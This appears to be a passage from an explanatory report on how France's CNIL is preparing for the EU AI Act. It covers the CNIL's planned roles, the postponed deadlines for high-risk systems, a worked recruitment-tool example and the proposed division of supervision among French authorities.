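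The best-known case in the plan was against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. By May 2023 the CNIL had received several complaints and opened an investigation, and the European authorities had set up a working group within the EDPB to coordinate their approach. The plan did not mention a role for the AI service in the investigation, although the service's job includes helping with such complaints.

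It is unclear how the French complaints ended. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been the lead authority for ChatGPT since February 2024, when OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI had no such establishment when the CNIL opened its investigation. National authorities could still pursue OpenAI's earlier conduct, so the change did not in itself end the CNIL's investigation.

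## How did the service prepare the CNIL for the EU AI Act?

The CNIL expects to have four roles in regulating AI. In May 2026 it firmly held two, its existing data protection role and a newer one protecting fundamental rights. The other two, enforcing the AI Act's bans and supervising the market for many high-risk systems, still depended on Parliament. The CNIL created the AI service partly to prepare for this work, but European data protection authorities had been asking for the work since 2021.

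### Preparation from 2021 to 2026

In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint opinion on it. They wanted each country to make its data protection authority the national supervisor for AI, since these authorities already enforced the law on AI systems that use personal data. They also asked for stricter bans, including one on automatically recognising people in public spaces.

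The final regulation gave them part of what they wanted. Countries can choose most of their supervisors freely, but for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes, they must choose the data protection authority or an equally independent body. So the CNIL had good reason to expect some of this work when the AI service began preparing for it in 2023.

In July 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force, the CNIL published its first questions and answers on the law. They explained how it overlaps with the GDPR. A high-risk system that uses no personal data, such as one that helps run a power station, falls only under the AI Act. Software that guesses people's interests for advertising may fall only under the GDPR, while a CV-sorting tool usually falls under both.

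The CNIL then made fitting the two laws together part of its strategic plan for 2025 to 2028. In 2025, an internal working group began learning from existing market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules. The CNIL's guidance programme for 2026 also covers some provisions of the AI Act, according to Digital Watch.

The CNIL hopes that data protection officers, who oversee GDPR compliance inside organisations, will also take a leading role in applying the AI Act. In a 2025 study by the CNIL, the labour ministry and the officers' professional association, 60% of officers said they were often involved in AI projects. They also reported a strong need for support and training.

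The AI service's documented contribution is mostly groundwork. Denis credits its creation with making the practical sheets for AI developers possible, and the engineer it sought to hire in 2025 was meant to help prepare for the AI Act. But the sheets are mainly about the GDPR, and Denis wrote in the CNIL's annual report of May 2026 that this work was no longer enough. The CNIL still had to adapt its methods to what she called a new trade and learn to apply the AI Act in practice.

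### The four roles

The CNIL's first role is its existing one as the data protection authority, which lets it act on any AI system that processes personal data, whatever the system's level of risk under the AI Act.

The CNIL's second role would be to enforce the AI Act's bans. Denis told the National Assembly in December 2025 that the CNIL would make sure nobody used AI for prohibited practices such as social scoring and real-time remote biometric identification. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Real-time remote biometric identification includes recognising faces in a crowd from live cameras. The Act allows the police to do this in a few cases, and under the government's plan, the CNIL would supervise those exceptions.

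The CNIL's third role, which it has officially held since 2025, is to protect fundamental rights. Bird & Bird's *Is there a specific enacted legislation regulating AI in your jurisdiction?* lists two other French bodies with the same role, the Defender of Rights and the consumer and competition directorate (DGCCRF). All three can obtain the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system when they need them for their own work, such as investigating discrimination. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. The CNIL describes this as a power to raise the alarm and carry out checks, but it does not make the CNIL the market surveillance authority.

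The fourth role, market surveillance, would add the most to the CNIL's work. It would cover many high-risk systems, including those used in biometrics, employment, migration and law enforcement. The CNIL would develop guidance on good practice, advise organisations, inspect systems and impose penalties. In some cases it would also certify systems. For example, if a biometric system intended for the police or immigration authorities needs an outside assessment, the Act requires the market surveillance authority to carry it out.

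### How checking a product differs from enforcing the GDPR

A GDPR investigation is about what an organisation does with personal data. The CNIL might ask an employer why it collects certain data, how long it keeps that information and whether it has told the people concerned. If the employer has broken the law, the CNIL can fine it or order it to change its practices.

A market surveillance authority starts with the product. It can check whether the developer has tested the system properly, written the required documents and applied the CE marking, which declares that a product meets EU rules. It can also test the system and, under strict conditions, examine the source code. It can act without a complaint, even if the system doesn't use personal data.

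If the authority finds that a system breaks the rules and poses a risk, it can order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. When the problem extends beyond its country, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within the time limit, the other countries must take similar measures.

As a market surveillance authority, the CNIL could also act more directly against foreign suppliers, because it could act against a product sold in France even if the supplier is based elsewhere. Under the GDPR, it often has to let another country's authority lead, as Ireland's does on ChatGPT.

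Some of the CNIL's existing skills would carry over, since its inspectors already examine software and documents. But it would also have to monitor the AI systems on sale and judge whether they are accurate and robust enough, even when nobody's privacy is at stake.

### The EU's new dates for high-risk systems

The EU has postponed the rules that would create most of this work, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and to those built into products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

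| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for countries to designate their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products |

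Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation, 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and was to take effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. According to a document published by the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, the Commission had argued that technical standards for high-risk systems were missing and that countries were late in designating their authorities. France was one of the late countries.

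The delay gives the CNIL 16 more months to prepare for stand-alone systems. For now, it also limits what the CNIL can do as a fundamental rights authority, since developers do not yet have to produce most of the documents it could ask for. The existing bans still apply, and the amending regulation added new ones, including one on generating sexual images of people without their consent.

### An example: a recruitment tool

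Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a French retailer uses it to decide whom to interview.

Under the GDPR, the retailer is responsible for how it uses the candidates' data. It must have a lawful basis, tell candidates what it is doing, and use only information relevant to the job. It will usually also have to assess the risks to candidates before it starts. The software company has its own GDPR duties if it trained the tool on real people's applications.

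The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The retailer cannot necessarily avoid this rule by having a recruiter approve the results. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. In 2026 the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* reported a sanction of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions.

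The AI Act places most of the duties on the software company. Before selling the tool, the company must manage the foreseeable risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. For a recruitment tool, the company assesses its own compliance. It then adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as candidates' ethnic origin. The Act allows the use of such data under strict conditions, and the 2026 amendments extended the permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The retailer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, and tell candidates that it is using the tool.

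A candidate can already complain to the CNIL about how the retailer used their data. If Parliament confirms the government's plan, the CNIL will also be able to act against the software company from December 2027. For instance, it could order the company to fix or withdraw a tool that ranks women unfairly, even if the retailer had followed the GDPR.

Different rules would apply if the tool claimed to read candidates' emotions from video interviews. The AI Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission considers that the ban covers recruitment. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the CNIL would enforce this ban in France. Until France designates an authority to enforce it, the CNIL has to rely on its GDPR powers.

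### Has Parliament confirmed the CNIL's new powers?

In May 2026, the CNIL wrote in its annual report that the government had given it four roles under the AI Act, subject to Parliament's confirmation, and that it expected further powers during the year. Two news reports overstated how settled these roles were. MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026), published the same day as the annual report, called the CNIL "the designated supervisory authority". Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches* more accurately described the market surveillance role as expected, but it also treated the CNIL as already designated to monitor prohibited uses.

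The Senate had amended a bill to address the CNIL's role in AI. In March 2025 deputies adopted an amendment to reverse the Senate's changes. According to the amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, the changes were premature, and a law would have to define each authority's powers by 2 August 2025. France missed that deadline.

The government published its plan on 9 September 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *France eyes decentralized EU AI Act enforcement in draft national law* that the plan came late and during political turmoil, but Parliament was expected to treat it as a technical matter, which could speed up its adoption. The government then removed the list of authorities from a bill adapting French law to EU rules before submitting the bill to Parliament.

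That bill had 70 articles, on subjects from gas networks to fishing. When the Senate's economic affairs committee adopted it on 4 February 2026, article 24 provided only that AI systems were subject to the AI Act. According to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), the committee expected the government to name the authorities by amendment and insisted that the full Senate be able to debate the choice. The bill was on the full Senate's agenda for later that month.

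The CNIL's statement in May shows that this debate had not settled the matter. The bill's final outcome and any changes Parliament made to the list are unclear, so it is safest to treat the CNIL's market surveillance role as planned and not yet law.

### Who would supervise what?

The plan from two economy ministry directorates (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025) divides high-risk systems mainly by use and would give the CNIL the widest remit.

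| Use of the AI system | Planned authority |
|---|---|
| Employment and managing workers | CNIL |
| Education | CNIL |
| Vocational training | DGCCRF |
| Law enforcement and border control | CNIL |
| Essential public and private services | CNIL; the banking and insurance supervisor (ACPR) for financial institutions |
| Justice | The highest courts for systems used by judicial authorities; CNIL for others |
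| Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom, the audiovisual and digital regulator |
| Critical infrastructure | Security officials in the economy and ecology ministries |

The AI-Regulation research site counts 17 market surveillance authorities in the plan. Its *EU AI Act Implementation* lists 15 uses of AI that the CNIL would supervise, 14 for the DGCCRF and seven for Arcom. Some uses are counted more than once because several authorities share them. The DGCCRF and Arcom would rarely supervise a use alone.

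They would jointly enforce the bans on manipulative techniques and on exploiting vulnerable people, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The DGCCRF would also share some of the work on prohibited practices with the CNIL. ANSSI and PEReN, the CNIL's partners in the PANAME project, would give all the authorities technical help, which could spare each from hiring its own specialists.

The CNIL would not be in charge of the network, although the Conseil d'État had recommended in 2022 that it should be. The DGE, the directorate for enterprise, would handle strategy and represent France on the European AI Board, while the DGCCRF would coordinate the authorities' day-to-day work.

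Guillaume Kasbarian, a deputy from the centrist group Ensemble pour la République, questioned the arrangement when Denis appeared before the National Assembly's law committee on 17 December 2025. According to the Assembly's record, he said it would involve about twenty bodies and asked who would do what, how the CNIL would carry out its part in practice, and how France could regulate AI without holding back the industry. Denis replied that product regulation normally works by sector.

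Her answer is convincing for AI built into products that already have a regulator. The medicines agency, for example, already knows medical devices and deals with their manufacturers. Her answer is less convincing for manipulation or election-related AI, where several authorities would cover the same subject and a company might not know which one to approach. Denis acknowledged part of the problem in the CNIL's annual report, writing that regulators with overlapping duties need robust procedures that often do not exist yet.

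### What the European Commission supervises

The French plan does not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office supervises them under the AI Act. 24matins' *AI Act* (2026) reported that the office has been able to evaluate and check large models since 2 August 2026. The July amendments also expanded the office's enforcement role.

The CNIL keeps its GDPR powers over these models when they involve personal data, though another country's authority may lead the case. If a French recruitment company built its tool on a large American model, the AI Office would supervise the model under the AI Act and, under the government's plan, the CNIL would supervise the recruitment tool.
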